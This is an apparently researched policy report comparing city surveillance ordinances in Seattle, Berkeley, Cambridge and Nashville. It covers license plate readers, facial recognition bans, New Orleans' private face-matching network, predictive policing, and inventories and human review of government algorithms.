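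Seattle's injury requirement is the harder obstacle. A driver might prove that an unapproved reader recorded a license plate but struggle to show that this caused an injury. The case would be much stronger if police had wrongly stopped the driver because of a false alert. Berkeley's ordinance has no injury requirement, and the words "person or entity" allow a privacy group to sue.

Berkeley's limits on attorney's fees make such a case expensive for the plaintiff. A winning plaintiff can recover fees only if the violation resulted from "arbitrary or capricious action", so an honest misreading of the law might not qualify. The plaintiff must also be personally obligated to pay the fees, which could rule out someone whose lawyer works for free. The $15,000 maximum would cover fewer than 38 hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour.

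Cambridge's April 2018 draft left enforcement to the city manager. The ACLU, in comments on PrivacySOS, called this "insufficient" and asked for a right to sue, payment of winning plaintiffs' legal fees and protection for whistleblowers. The council passed a later version that December, but it is unclear whether that version added any of these. Berkeley protects whistleblowers, which could matter more than the right to sue, since a city employee is more likely than a resident to know when someone breaks a use policy.

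### If a resident finds an unapproved plate reader

A resident who suspects that the council never approved a particular license plate reader could have difficulty confirming it. Berkeley's 2025 report places the city's 52 fixed readers at entrances to the city and on busy streets but gives no addresses, so a resident would have trouble telling an unapproved reader from the approved ones. Nashville's 2022 rules require a sign beside each fixed reader, so a missing sign would be a useful clue.

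**Seattle.** The resident could first ask the chief technology officer, without a waiting period, to order the department to stop using the reader. Before suing, the resident would write to the City Attorney's Office and identify the section of the ordinance that the city had broken. The city would have until May 31 to address the concern. It might remove the reader, or reply that an existing approval covers it. According to a later city ordinance, the police have already submitted an impact report on their plate readers, so the resident would need to compare the new reader with that report. If the city did nothing, the resident could ask a judge to order it to comply, but would have to prove an injury.

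In Berkeley, the resident would serve the notice on the city clerk, and the city would have the same 90 days to remedy the violation. Removing the reader should be enough. The city might also ask the council to approve it within the 90 days, though the ordinance doesn't say whether late approval is a remedy. If the city confirmed and fixed the violation, it would have to explain the correction on its website. Otherwise, the resident could seek an injunction without proving the kind of injury Seattle requires.

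Evidence could also be lost during the 90 days. Berkeley normally keeps records from its fixed readers for 30 days, so records from March 2 would be gone by early April unless someone preserved them. A resident who wanted to prove that the reader had recorded a particular car should use the first letter to ask the city to preserve the record.

In Cambridge, the resident's surest route is to write to the city manager and ask councillors to put the reader on their agenda. In October 2025, the council asked the police to switch off the city's readers without waiting for an annual report or a court. If the enforcement clause in the April 2018 draft became law, the manager would also have a legal duty to act. Without a response from the manager or council, the resident might have to wait for the next March 1 report to learn who had used the reader and with whom they had shared its data.

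Nashville's ordinance provides no notice procedure, waiting period or right to sue. A resident could contact a councilmember. They could also contact the district attorney or public defender, either of whom may ask the council to suspend a license plate reader. The police might reply that the council approved full use of the readers in 2023. Another department would have a weaker defense, because the 2022 rules require each department to complete its own trial of the readers and get the council's approval.

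Police might also claim that the reader was temporary and part of an investigation. The council has made that argument harder. In September 2026, it voted 27–3 to require approval for ongoing and pilot surveillance programs so that they could not be treated as temporary law enforcement exceptions, according to The Pamphleteer's *BL2026-1498* (2026).

If officials decided they had fixed the problem, a resident would have little recourse. The ordinance gave residents no way to dispute Mayor O'Connell's conclusion that partly disabling Fusus made up for the missing council vote.

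### Lawsuits

No court seems to have issued a reported ruling in a resident's suit under any of the four ordinances. This doesn't show that departments have complied, because the 90-day period lets a city fix a problem before anyone can sue, and the limits on injury and fees would discourage many people with a valid complaint.

In Oakland, by comparison, Brian Hofer and his organization sued the city in 2021 over its license plate reader records. Hofer knew which records the police should have had because he had spent years on the Privacy Advisory Commission reviewing their policies. A resident who knew only that the cameras existed would have had much less information to work with.

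Berkeley's city attorneys have warned that the city's Flock cameras could lead to lawsuits. Farrell (2026), citing Berkeleyside, reported that in a confidential memo they called data protections unreliable and accused Flock of "simple negligence". A plaintiff might sue under California's plate reader law instead of the city's surveillance ordinance to avoid the ordinance's 90-day wait and cap on fees.

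## Facial recognition under approval rules and bans

Berkeley and Cambridge at first let departments use facial recognition if the council approved, as with any other surveillance technology. Both councils banned it less than two years after passing their ordinances. Seattle and Nashville still rely on approval and on limits for particular camera systems. Seattle also relies on state law.

### How a face search works

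A detective usually starts with a picture of an unknown person, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. Facial recognition software finds the face and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that represents its features. It compares this template with those in a database, often of booking or driver's license photos, and ranks the most similar faces. Someone then decides whether any of these candidates is the person in the picture.

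Facial recognition software can produce candidates even when the person in the image isn't in the database. The top candidate is then only a lookalike, but may be a very convincing one, because the software has picked that face out of thousands or millions for its resemblance. A department can require a minimum similarity score, but raising the minimum also excludes more true matches.

Live facial recognition compares everyone who passes a camera with a watch list, so even a low error rate can produce many false alerts. If 20,000 people passed in a day and the software wrongly matched one in 1,000 of them, police would get 20 false alerts. If two people on the list also walked by and the software correctly matched both, 20 of the day's 22 alerts would be wrong.

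### Why two councils preferred a ban

In *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99*, Berkeley councilmembers Harrison and Davila (2019) argued that facial recognition conflicts with the Constitution in a way that no use policy could fix. A warrant must name the person or thing that police want to seize, but a system that scans crowds searches everyone. They also expected people to avoid protests if the government could identify everyone there. In the 1970s, San Francisco police and other local agencies had kept files on more than 100,000 people, including union members and anti-war activists. Those files took decades to build, and the councilmembers cited an estimate that facial recognition could gather as much information in a few hours.

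The argument that facial recognition is inherently unconstitutional is much stronger against live scanning than against a search for one suspect in a set of booking photos. Courts have not adopted it. But a council can ban the technology without waiting for a court, and then it doesn't have to decide, case by case, when a search for one person has become surveillance of a crowd.

In Cambridge, Marc McGovern's argument was more conditional. GBH's *Cambridge votes to ban face surveillance technology* (2020) reports that he wanted the city to hold off until surveillance could be proven safe. He had "tremendous faith" in the police commissioner but pointed to governments, including China's, that had misused the technology. Crockford likewise called for a statewide moratorium until legal protections were in place.

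More accurate facial recognition software would resolve part of McGovern's objection, but it would also be more effective for the mass tracking that Harrison and Davila feared.

### Berkeley's ban

Berkeley's council passed its face recognition ban 9–0 on first reading on October 15, 2019. The city defines the technology as any "automated or semi-automated process" that helps identify someone or confirm their identity from their face, so a vendor can't avoid the ban by leaving the final decision to a human.

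Berkeley's city manager and anyone acting on the manager's behalf, including the police, may not "obtain, retain, request, access, or use" facial recognition technology or any information obtained from it. A detective therefore may not ask a neighboring department to run a search, and may not use the results of one. A ban on only owning the software would have allowed such requests.

The ban applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the surveillance chapter, so it appears to override the chapter's emergency exception. For example, after a kidnapping, the city manager could borrow a drone without a council vote but could not ask for a facial recognition search on the kidnapper.

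There are three exceptions:

- **Personal devices.** Staff may use ordinary phones and tablets for city business, including those that unlock by recognizing the owner's face. The exception covers only devices that nobody has modified beyond the manufacturer's standard capabilities, so an officer who installed a face search app would have trouble relying on it.
- **Unsolicited evidence.** The city may receive evidence about a specific crime that facial recognition may have generated, as long as nobody intentionally solicited it.
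- **Accidental receipt.** If staff receive other face search results by accident, they do not violate the ban as long as they promptly destroy all copies and do not use the information. The city must log the incident in its annual surveillance report, along with what it has done to prevent further use or transmission.

The third exception requires staff to destroy the information and not use it "for any purpose", but under the ordinance's last clause, nothing in the chapter limits the use of "such information" in a criminal investigation. One way to reconcile the two is to let police keep unsolicited evidence about a specific crime and make them destroy everything else. A police lawyer could argue more broadly that officers may use any accidental match in any criminal case.

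The exceptions also leave unclear what counts as asking for a face search. Suppose Berkeley detectives send other agencies a photo of a robbery suspect and ask, "Do you know this person?" Another department runs the photo through its facial recognition software and replies with a name. The detectives asked for an identification, but not for a face search. The ordinance does not require them to find out how the other department got the name, and the city can log the result only if someone knows it came from facial recognition.

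California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023, so Berkeley has less support from state law than it did in 2019.

### Cambridge's ban and Massachusetts law

On January 13, 2020, Cambridge's council voted 9–0 to ban city use of facial recognition. According to Boston.com's *Cambridge becomes the largest Massachusetts city to ban facial recognition* (2020), the measure prohibits city departments from intentionally accessing or using the technology or any information obtained from it. The word "intentionally" suggests that, as in Berkeley, receiving such information by accident is not a violation.

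The City of Cambridge's 2019 use policy let police obtain outside data without a council vote, which could have allowed a detective to get face search results from the state police. Cambridge's facial recognition ban now prohibits intentionally accessing those results.

Police policies in Cambridge also prohibit searching video with facial recognition, but they make an exception. The Cambridge Police Department's *Body Worn Cameras* (2025) allows officers to use "recognition software" on the recording of a particular incident if they have reason to believe that a specific suspect, or someone who needs help, appears in it. The officer's direct supervisor must approve. The department's policy for fixed cameras has the same exception.

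If "recognition software" includes facial recognition, the exception permits what the ordinance forbids, and a department policy can't override an ordinance. The exception would also contradict the city's public position. According to the Cambridge Police Department's *Cambridge Police Body-Worn Camera Program* page, the city and the department have "explicitly banned" facial recognition software across the technologies police use. The term could instead mean software that recognizes clothing or vehicles, but the policies don't define it. An officer reading only the policy could reasonably conclude that a supervisor's permission is enough to use facial recognition.

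Massachusetts law also makes that reading hard to defend. The state's police reform law, enacted in December 2020, requires police departments to send written requests for face searches to the state's motor vehicle registry, the state police or the FBI. Departments generally need a court order, and to get one they must show reasonable grounds to believe that the information would be relevant and material to a criminal investigation. This standard is easier to meet than probable cause. Police do not need an order in an emergency or to identify someone who has died.

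The state law doesn't require any department to request a search, so Cambridge's stricter ban should still apply. A Cambridge detective could get a court order that satisfied state law and still violate the city's ordinance.

### Seattle and Nashville

Seattle's ordinance doesn't ban facial recognition, but software that identifies people by their faces fits its definition of surveillance technology, so the police would need the council to approve it by ordinance. The facial recognition ban that Councilmember Kettle cited in defending the street cameras presumably comes from the council's conditions for approving them or from police policy. A ban limited to those cameras wouldn't necessarily stop a detective from running a photo through other software.

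Washington State's law on government facial recognition, Chapter 43.386 of the state code, fills some of the gap. Before an agency uses the technology, it must notify its legislative body, publish an accountability report and hold community meetings. Police generally need a warrant for live identification or continuous tracking, except in an emergency. The law allows a search like the one at the start of this section, but police may not use a match as the only basis for probable cause.

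Nashville's general definition also covers facial recognition, but the city's only clear ban on it applies to the network of police and private cameras that the council regulated in 2025. Nashville's exception for investigations matters more because Tennessee appears to have no general law comparable to Washington's. The exception seems to let police with reasonable suspicion use face search software temporarily without a vote. The council's September 2026 amendment makes it harder to use that exception for an ongoing subscription.

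### Three test cases

| Case | Berkeley | Cambridge | Seattle | Nashville |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A detective asks another agency to run a face search | Banned | Banned, even with the court order that state law requires | Unclear under the ordinance; state law limits use of the result | Probably allowed in an investigation with reasonable suspicion |
| A vendor adds face matching to existing cameras | Banned | Use banned | Probably needs approval; state law adds its own steps | Banned on the regulated camera network; otherwise unclear |
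| Software finds people by clothing or build | Outside the ban; needs approval as a new manner of use | Probably outside the ban; police policy limits biometric searches | Probably needs approval as a new manner of use | Outside the ban; may not need a vote |

In the first case, Seattle's ordinance requires the detective to get the council's approval if a single request amounts to "directing" another agency to operate surveillance technology on the city's behalf. If the other agency is only sharing information it could have gathered anyway, the ordinance has little effect.

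Berkeley's ban may be stricter than its council realized. Its exception for accidental receipt covers information from facial recognition, but not the technology itself. If a routine update adds face matching to the city's cameras, the city may have "obtained" banned software even if nobody turns it on. The safest response would be to make the vendor remove the feature, which is easier if the contract requires it.

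All the bans work poorly in the third case. If police search for a man in a green jacket and follow him through several cameras to a parked car, they can look up its license plate and learn who owns it without analyzing anyone's face. Somerville's definition (City of Somerville, 2019) is broader than Berkeley's and includes software that captures information about a person from facial characteristics, but it still doesn't cover tracking someone by his jacket.

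Approval rules can cover technology that a ban on facial recognition leaves out. Berkeley's ordinance lists "gait analysis software", which recognizes people by how they walk, as surveillance technology, so the police would need a vote to acquire it. Cambridge's police policies prohibit searches with "any biometric technology". That could include software that measures someone's build, but probably not software that searches for a jacket.

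### New Orleans and the private camera network

In New Orleans, police have received face matches from a system the city neither owns nor controls. The city had banned facial recognition, but Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that police had been using it for years anyway. In 2022, at Mayor LaToya Cantrell's request, the council replaced the ban with rules for limited use. Police could use facial recognition only after an incident and with a supervisor's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA's facial recognition push raises legal and civil rights questions*.

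Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, has a network of more than 5,000 cameras, over 200 of them with facial recognition. Homes and businesses pay a monthly fee to take part. SecurityInfoWatch's *Who Controls Live Facial Recognition?* describes a "hot list" of about 250 people, some wanted by police and others whom the nonprofit itself considers involved in violent crime. The nonprofit therefore helps decide whom the police should look for.

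When the software found a possible match, it alerted officers through a phone app. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025) reported that police paused the alerts in April 2025, after using information from the network for at least two years. The Washington Post had been asking about the arrangement and published its investigation in May. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick had concluded that the alerts probably violated the 2022 ordinance. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public that the law allowed facial recognition, but not "this type of live facial recognition from a third-party entity."

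Kirkpatrick still wanted live alerts. Project NOLA used facial recognition to track one of the ten men who escaped from the city's jail on May 16. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that Kirkpatrick cited this case and the January 1 attack on Bourbon Street when she asked the council to change the law. According to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, she supported a live program run by the city, with limits and without Project NOLA.

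The proposed New Orleans ordinance would have let either the police or an outside operator scan public places for people on a watch list. Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program* reports that the ordinance would have barred using the data for immigration enforcement or against people seeking abortions. After several postponements, Councilmember Oliver Thomas withdrew it in August 2025. His mayoral campaign said the ordinance needed "further study on impacts" and cited a new state law on immigration enforcement.

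The 2022 rules appear to have remained in force in 2026, though it is unclear whether police have resumed receiving live alerts. Project NOLA's private network was still running in August, according to *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, a highly critical article in Current Affairs. Withdrawing the proposal did not stop Project NOLA from scanning faces, because the city's rules govern what the police do.

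Berkeley's ban would probably prohibit its officers from signing up for such alerts, since they would be requesting and accessing face matches. But the exception for unsolicited evidence might apply if a private group called the police, unasked, to say that a robbery suspect was outside a particular bar. That argument would weaken each time the police welcomed such a call. The ordinance described in the Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020) also bars agreements to obtain face surveillance from third parties. But Bolts' *New Orleans live facial recognition and immigration* called the arrangement in New Orleans "informal", so a rule that covered only agreements might have missed it.

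### Accuracy, wrongful arrests and the case for regulated use

The evidence behind the 2019 and 2020 bans is now old. Harrison and Davila cited an ACLU test in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with photos of people who had been arrested. Supporters of Cambridge's ban cited a December 2019 study by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found that most commercial systems misidentified women and members of minority groups at higher rates. In newer NIST tests, the best programs make very few errors on clear, front-facing photos. But accuracy still falls when the image is poor, and police often have only a blurry image taken from above.

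Better software also doesn't ensure that police check its results. In 2019 Detroit's police chief, James Craig, called his department's process very rigorous. Two analysts and a supervisor had to agree on a match, and only about 30 percent of 500 photos had gone on to detectives, according to Biometric Update's *Cambridge moves forward with biometric facial recognition ban as police refine uses*. In January 2020, Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams because of a false match from an earlier state police search. The ACLU's *Boston Bans Face Recognition Surveillance* (2020) links the case to Boston's vote for a ban. Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 and agreed not to arrest people based on face search results alone.

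By January 2025, The Washington Post had identified at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. The number could be higher, because police don't always tell defendants that facial recognition software first identified them as suspects. Without a count of all searches, nobody can calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

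Supporters of regulated use argue that a face match can be a useful lead if officers then look for independent evidence. They add that witnesses misidentify people too, and that a ban gives up solvable cases to prevent errors that careful police work should catch. Kirkpatrick's example of the escaped prisoner supports this argument well because police had an urgent reason to find a known man. It doesn't show how often live alerts help, or whether officers would have found him anyway.

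Rules for limited use would also bring searches into the open, whereas New Orleans police used facial recognition secretly under a ban. But the police also broke the more permissive rules that followed, for about two years, until reporters asked about the facial recognition alerts. Berkeley's requirement to log face search results would help under either a ban or limited-use rules, provided officers recognize such results and report them.

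## Predictive policing and other automated decision systems

Surveillance ordinances mainly regulate how a city collects information about people. An automated decision system may collect nothing and still do harm through what it infers from records the city already holds, for example by marking a block as a likely site of crime or giving a family a low score for a service. A council that controls every camera can therefore still have little say over the software that interprets the data. The facial recognition bans in Berkeley and Cambridge cover only one such inference, identifying a person from their face.

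### How a crime forecast can mislead

Some predictive policing software forecasts where crime is likely to occur. It typically divides a city into small cells, counts past incidents in each, and ranks the cells by the estimated risk of another crime. Commanders can then send patrols to the highest-ranked cells. Other software uses records such as arrests to score people on how likely they are to commit a crime or become a victim.

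These records partly reflect where officers were. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 drug offenses a month. Police patrol the first heavily and discover 30, but patrol the second lightly and discover 10. Software that learns from these records will rate the first neighborhood as three times as risky, although both have the same amount of crime. If police then move more officers there, the next month's records will be even more lopsided.

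The Oakland City Council gave a similar reason in its 2021 ordinance banning the technology, stating that arrest data "can encode patterns of racist policing behavior". The problem should be smaller for burglary or car theft, which victims report whether or not a patrol is nearby. But people in some neighborhoods are less willing to call the police, so these records can also be misleading.

### What the four definitions cover

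A crime forecast can run entirely on reports that officers have typed, so it would probably fall outside Berkeley's ordinance, which applies to technology that collects information. The city's code also exempts "municipal agency databases". That exemption lapses if the city adds a surveillance technology to a database, but forecasting software would still collect nothing. The code does name two kinds of analytic software, for social media and for recognizing people by how they walk. Both usually take in new posts or video, so they fit a definition about collection better than a forecast does.

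Seattle's definition is wider in one respect because it covers software that analyzes people as well as software that observes them, but the people must be identifiable. A forecast that burglary is likely near a certain corner on Friday night identifies nobody, even though officers will act on it by stopping people who live there. A list of named residents with risk scores would be much easier to bring under the ordinance.

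Seattle's 2017 ordinance says the yearly review of police technology should examine how the police analyze patterns "to predict suspect, individual, or group-affiliation behavior". But the review covers only products the city has already classed as surveillance technology, so it can't bring a forecasting program under the law.

Nashville's council removed predictive policing software from the law's list of examples before passing it, but kept "analyzing" in the general definition. According to the Nashville Metro Council's archive page, the law also exempts city databases that contain no data from surveillance technology. This exemption could cover a database of officers' written reports, but not one of plate reader records. A vendor could also argue that its software falls under the exemption for technology that collects data in anonymized form, since forecasts about places can be made without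 names.

Cambridge's ordinance is the most likely of the four to cover predictive policing. The April 2018 draft named it in the same words as the ACLU of Massachusetts's model ordinance. When the council passed a revised version that December, the ACLU of Massachusetts, which had helped negotiate the text, listed predictive policing software among the technologies it covered. That list is good evidence of what the law was meant to cover. But if the final wording matches the draft, the provision applies to software that analyzes data "from Surveillance Technology", and a department could argue that a forecast built only on crime reports doesn't qualify.

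Cambridge's ordinance governs the "collection, use, and retention" of surveillance data, according to the city's 2019 policy. Calculating a risk score from plate reader records would be a use of that data, even if the software collected no data itself.

The table applies these definitions to four systems. Most of the entries are judgments about how a city lawyer would probably read the text.

| System | Seattle | Berkeley | Nashville | Cambridge |
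| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast of where crime will happen | Probably outside: no identifiable person | Probably outside: collects nothing | Open: "analyzing" may cover it, but the council took it off the list | Probably covered |
| Risk scores for named people, from police records | Probably covered | Probably outside: collects nothing | Open, with a stronger case for coverage | Probably covered |
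| Search tool that links plate reader, camera and police records | Probably covered if it tracks identifiable people | Open, but the police submitted one | Open, but the council took such software off the list | Probably covered |
| Score for benefit or job applicants, from their own forms | Outside: applicants supplied the data | Probably outside | Probably outside | Probably outside |

The last row shows how poorly a surveillance law fits decisions about benefits and hiring. Seattle's ordinance excludes information that people knowingly submit to receive a city service, such as answers on a form, even if they do not know that software will score it.

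Nashville's ordinance has a larger gap in housing because it entirely exempts the Metropolitan Development and Housing Agency. The agency could use tenant-screening software without a council vote, even if the software drew on surveillance data.

Many of the systems that decide who gets public benefits belong to states, which a city ordinance can't regulate. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared 30 cases of government AI and found that states often used it to control access, particularly in welfare and public health, while cities tended to use it for everyday operations and services to residents. Dedyaev did not choose the cases to be representative, so they can't show how many cities score applicants.

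### Berkeley's search software

Berkeley's police want investigative search software that collects no data itself, and they have not said clearly whether it needs approval. A councilmember's March summary of the Flock package, published by the City of Berkeley, listed a contract for investigative software but no acquisition report or use policy. By June the police had submitted both. They wrote that their report met the ordinance's requirements "to the extent that it might be required", which leaves them free to argue later that no report was required.

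The software in the City of Berkeley's June proposal would match cases to one another, build timelines and show relationships among records. In the proposal, the police acknowledged that combined records can reveal more than separate ones about where people go, whom they know and what they do. They also acknowledged that some of the records reflect historical patterns of police contact, which has fallen unevenly across communities, and that careless searches could reinforce those patterns. The police's own assessment of these risks is a good argument for requiring such assessments.

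The proposed policy's ban on "dragnet searches" would probably rule out a citywide crime forecast, although the policy doesn't mention predictive policing. A looser clause requires each query to have a case or incident number, "a case type, and/or a documented reason", so an officer could argue that a reason alone is enough. The council could remove the ambiguity by changing "and/or" to "and".

The policy also addresses where a vendor gets its data. After news reports that at least one company had explored using data from breaches and dark-web marketplaces, the police proposed banning such data and requiring a written assurance from the vendor. This matters because a city could draw conclusions about someone from information it never collected itself.

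The police impact assessment did not include an estimate of how often such software links the wrong people or cases. Berkeley's ordinance doesn't require that estimate.

### The algorithms that Seattle officials missed

Even a well-written definition may fail if the officials who apply it don't recognize an algorithm. *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019) examines what surveillance laws could teach governments about regulating algorithms. It uses Seattle's 2017 ordinance as its main case and surveys efforts in five other cities.

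Young and colleagues found useful features in the laws, including detailed descriptions of each technology, public engagement and procedures for deciding which uses are acceptable. Councils had not designed these procedures for algorithms, but the researchers thought the procedures could help reveal when a system affects some groups more than others.

They also found that, "in notable cases", government employees did not recognize that surveillance technologies they regulated relied on algorithms or machine learning. Machine learning software finds patterns in examples instead of following only rules that a programmer has written. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by some of the same researchers, states the Seattle finding more strongly. It reports that the city staff responsible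 for the ordinance did not consider any of their surveillance technologies algorithmic. Several of the tools used machine learning to read text in images or recognize faces. The staff had focused on what data the tools collected and what that meant for privacy.

Officials who think of a license plate reader as a camera, for example, will ask where it is and how long the city keeps the pictures. They may not ask how often the software misreads a plate, or whether it can identify which state issued it. Katell and colleagues note that some systems can't identify the state, so the software could confuse an Arizona driver with a Pennsylvania driver who has a similar plate number.

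Young and colleagues recommended that laws distinguish more precisely between types of analytic and information systems, and that cities build risk assessments into the process. Their case study covers the ordinance's first two years, so it can't show how common the mistake was elsewhere or whether Seattle's staff would make it today.

More recent records suggest that Seattle's officials now notice AI when a vendor advertises it, but still don't have to assess it. In 2026 the city reviewed Pocketalk, a translation app, and described it as "powered by AI-enhanced technology". Seattle Information Technology classed it as outside the surveillance definition and marked the remaining criteria "N/A". The department's *2025 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2025) records the same conclusion about Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Both decisions look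 correct under the ordinance. But a wrong translation could seriously affect someone asking the city for help, and the review form has no question about the app's accuracy.

### The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit

Katell and colleagues designed their toolkit to help people outside government find and question these systems. It has three parts:

- **A flowchart** helps a reader work out whether a technology only collects data or also analyzes it, makes judgments or takes actions.
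- **A questionnaire** covers how a system might fail and how it might discriminate even when it works correctly.
- **An online demonstration** shows how facial recognition can produce different results for people with different skin tones.

A resident applying the flowchart to a plate reader would look beyond the camera to the software that reads the characters and compares them with a list. The resident would then use the questionnaire to ask about errors and about the list. If the list includes cars with unpaid parking tickets, a reader that makes no errors may still direct police toward poor drivers.

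The researchers first planned the toolkit for government employees, but shifted their focus to community organizers at the encouragement of a civil rights organization they worked with. In the summer of 2019 they held design sessions with members of partner groups and three panels with people from communities that surveillance had harmed. The organizers wanted less technical language, while the data scientists present preferred fuller explanations. The final version was shorter and focused more on harm.

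The demonstration is useful for teaching but is weak evidence about facial recognition. It compared ten celebrity photos with a database of 60 and displayed the eight closest matches for each. Katell and colleagues worried that it might lead people to think accuracy was the only problem, when a fully accurate system could be more dangerous.

They also worried that people could misuse checklists in general. Wealthy communities have used environmental reviews to slow or stop housing they didn't want, and people could use algorithm reviews the same way. One remedy they suggested was an independent review of benefits as well as risks. The paper explains how the researchers designed the toolkit but doesn't test whether it changed any city's decision.

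### How an accurate plate reader can give many false alerts

A hypothetical example helps explain the toolkit's questions. Suppose a city's license plate readers scan 1,000,000 plates in a month. The software wrongly matches one scan in 10,000 to a list of wanted vehicles and correctly matches 200 scans.

- False alerts: 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100
- Correct alerts: 200
- Total alerts: 100 + 200 = 300
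- Share of alerts that are wrong: 100 ÷ 300, or one in three

A vendor could truthfully say that the software gives a false alert on only 0.01 percent of scans. An officer who receives an alert would still have a one-in-three chance of stopping the wrong car, unless someone checked the plate first. The two figures differ because wanted cars are rare. With the same 100 false alerts but only 20 correct matches, about 83 percent of alerts would be false.

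A council therefore needs to know how many scans, false alerts and correct alerts there were. It would also help to know how many wanted cars the plate readers missed, since a department can reduce false alerts by making the software more cautious. Even a correctly read plate can lead to a bad stop if the list of wanted cars is out of date.

None of the four cities requires these figures in an impact report before the council votes. Nashville's police must report matches and misreads, which the council could use to approximate the false alert rate, but only once the license plate readers are in full use.

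Oakland's ordinance comes closest to requiring a false alert rate. In the impact report, staff must list any "scores, reports, logic or algorithm used", address whether the technology is "biased via algorithm", and include any available quantitative evidence of how well it worked in other places. A good report might include a false alert rate, but the ordinance doesn't expressly require it.

The same calculation applies to newer camera software. PubliCola reports that Seattle's police use "object identification" software, which searches for things like vehicles, purses and clothing colors, and that the software often misidentifies objects and people. If an officer searches footage of thousands of passersby for one person in a gray coat, even a small error rate could produce more wrong matches than right ones.

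### Banning predictive policing

Oakland's 2021 ordinance prohibits the city from obtaining or using predictive policing technology, or information that comes from it. The definition covers algorithms that use existing data to predict places or times with a high risk of crime, as well as "individuals or groups who are likely to be connected to a crime". Seattle's definition probably doesn't cover place forecasts.

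The ban doesn't cover software used "solely to visualize, chart, or map past criminal activity". A commander may use a map of last month's burglaries to send officers to the area with the most, because the commander is making the prediction rather than the software. This exemption is sensible, since a city could hardly forbid its police to know where crimes happened. But bias in the underlying records remains, and a patrol plan based on such a map could repeat it.

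Oakland's ban on predictive policing may also cover software that its approval rules exempt. The city excludes police records and dispatch systems from its definition of surveillance technology, but it defines predictive policing separately and bans it regardless of the rest of the chapter. If a vendor added crime forecasts to an exempt records system, the city still could not use the forecasts.

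Santa Cruz, California, conditionally bans predictive policing. Under *Chapter 9.85* (2020) of its municipal code, the council may approve the technology by resolution if it finds that the technology is consistent with scientifically validated and peer-reviewed research, protects everyone's civil rights and "will not perpetuate bias". The last condition is very hard to satisfy with records that reflect past policing. But the council makes the finding itself, so a future majority could approve a product on weak evidence.

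A city can also name predictive policing software in its ordinance without banning it. Sebastopol's municipal code lists software "designed to forecast criminal activity or criminality" as surveillance technology. Berkeley could add the same words to its list, but it would also need to change its general definition to avoid disputes over whether forecasting counts as collection.

A ban on predictive policing is the simplest remedy to apply, but it covers only policing. Oakland's ban does not cover software that ranks applicants for housing, benefits or city jobs.

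### Inventories, AI policies and human review

A public inventory of algorithms can cover all of these systems. It lists the ones the city uses and, ideally, what each one does, what data it needs and who is responsible for it. But it doesn't give anyone the power to refuse a system.

An inventory of automated decision systems also needs a workable definition of them. Katell and colleagues point out that someone could use even a Microsoft Excel spreadsheet to make automated decisions. An inventory that included every spreadsheet would be useless, but one limited to products that vendors call "AI" could leave out older license plate readers. This can take a lot of work. In 2018, New York City convened a task force of experts from universities, industry, civil society and city agencies just to recommend how to govern automated decision systems.

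Neither the 2017 ordinances in Seattle and Nashville nor Berkeley's current definitions require an inventory of algorithms. Seattle's quarterly list of technology reviews is a partial substitute, since it includes products such as Pocketalk and Copilot. But it covers only requests for new, nonstandard technology and sorts them by whether the technology is surveillance. A resident could use the list to find a new AI product but not to learn which city decisions depend on such products.

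City AI policies can go further by telling staff how they may use a system. A mayor or city manager can apply one policy to chatbots, translation apps and hiring software without deciding whether any of them is surveillance. But an administrative policy is usually easier to change than an ordinance, and the council may never vote on it. A policy that requires testing and approval before use protects people more than one that only tells employees to be careful.

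Berkeley's police proposed a set of AI principles along with their search software. The principles would apply to any integrated system, whatever its technical design. They would require independent evidence to support AI leads, and no system could start or carry out an investigative action unless a person had reviewed and authorized it. The rules would cover police investigations, but not benefits or hiring.

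Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world and compared the assumptions behind them with research on how people use algorithms. He found that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies require, and may trust a flawed prediction or reject an accurate one. Green argues that the policies can do harm by making a bad system seem acceptable and shifting blame from the agency that chose it to the employee who used it.

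Berkeley's rule requires officers to have evidence from another source, which makes it stronger than a rule that only requires a person to approve the result. It would work best if officers also looked for evidence that the software was wrong, because an officer who already believes a match may notice only the facts that support it.

Green would require an agency to show in advance that human review works. Researchers would first study how ordinary people use the algorithm, then test it with the professionals who would rely on it. If the agency adopted the system, it would keep monitoring how often staff overrode it and whether their overrides differed by race. The algorithm would also have to suit the decision, and the case for using one is weaker when the decision depends more on individual circumstances.

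| Remedy | What it covers | Benefits, housing and hiring | Who can stop a system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oakland's ban | Forecasts of crime by place, time or person | No | The ban itself; residents can sue |
| Santa Cruz's conditional ban | Predictive policing and facial recognition | No | Council, by withholding approval |
| Seattle's quarterly list | New, nonstandard city technology | Yes, but reviewed only for surveillance | Council, if it designates the product as surveillance |
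| Berkeley's proposed AI principles | AI in police systems | No | Council, before it authorizes a contract |
| Green's proposal | Algorithms in high-stakes government decisions | Yes | The public or an elected body, before use |

### Amending the ordinance or passing a separate law

The best argument for amending a surveillance ordinance is that the city already has a process for publishing a report, hearing from the public and holding a vote. Green cites Cambridge's ordinance as a model for how local governments could approve algorithms. Young and colleagues also thought the existing procedures offered useful lessons.

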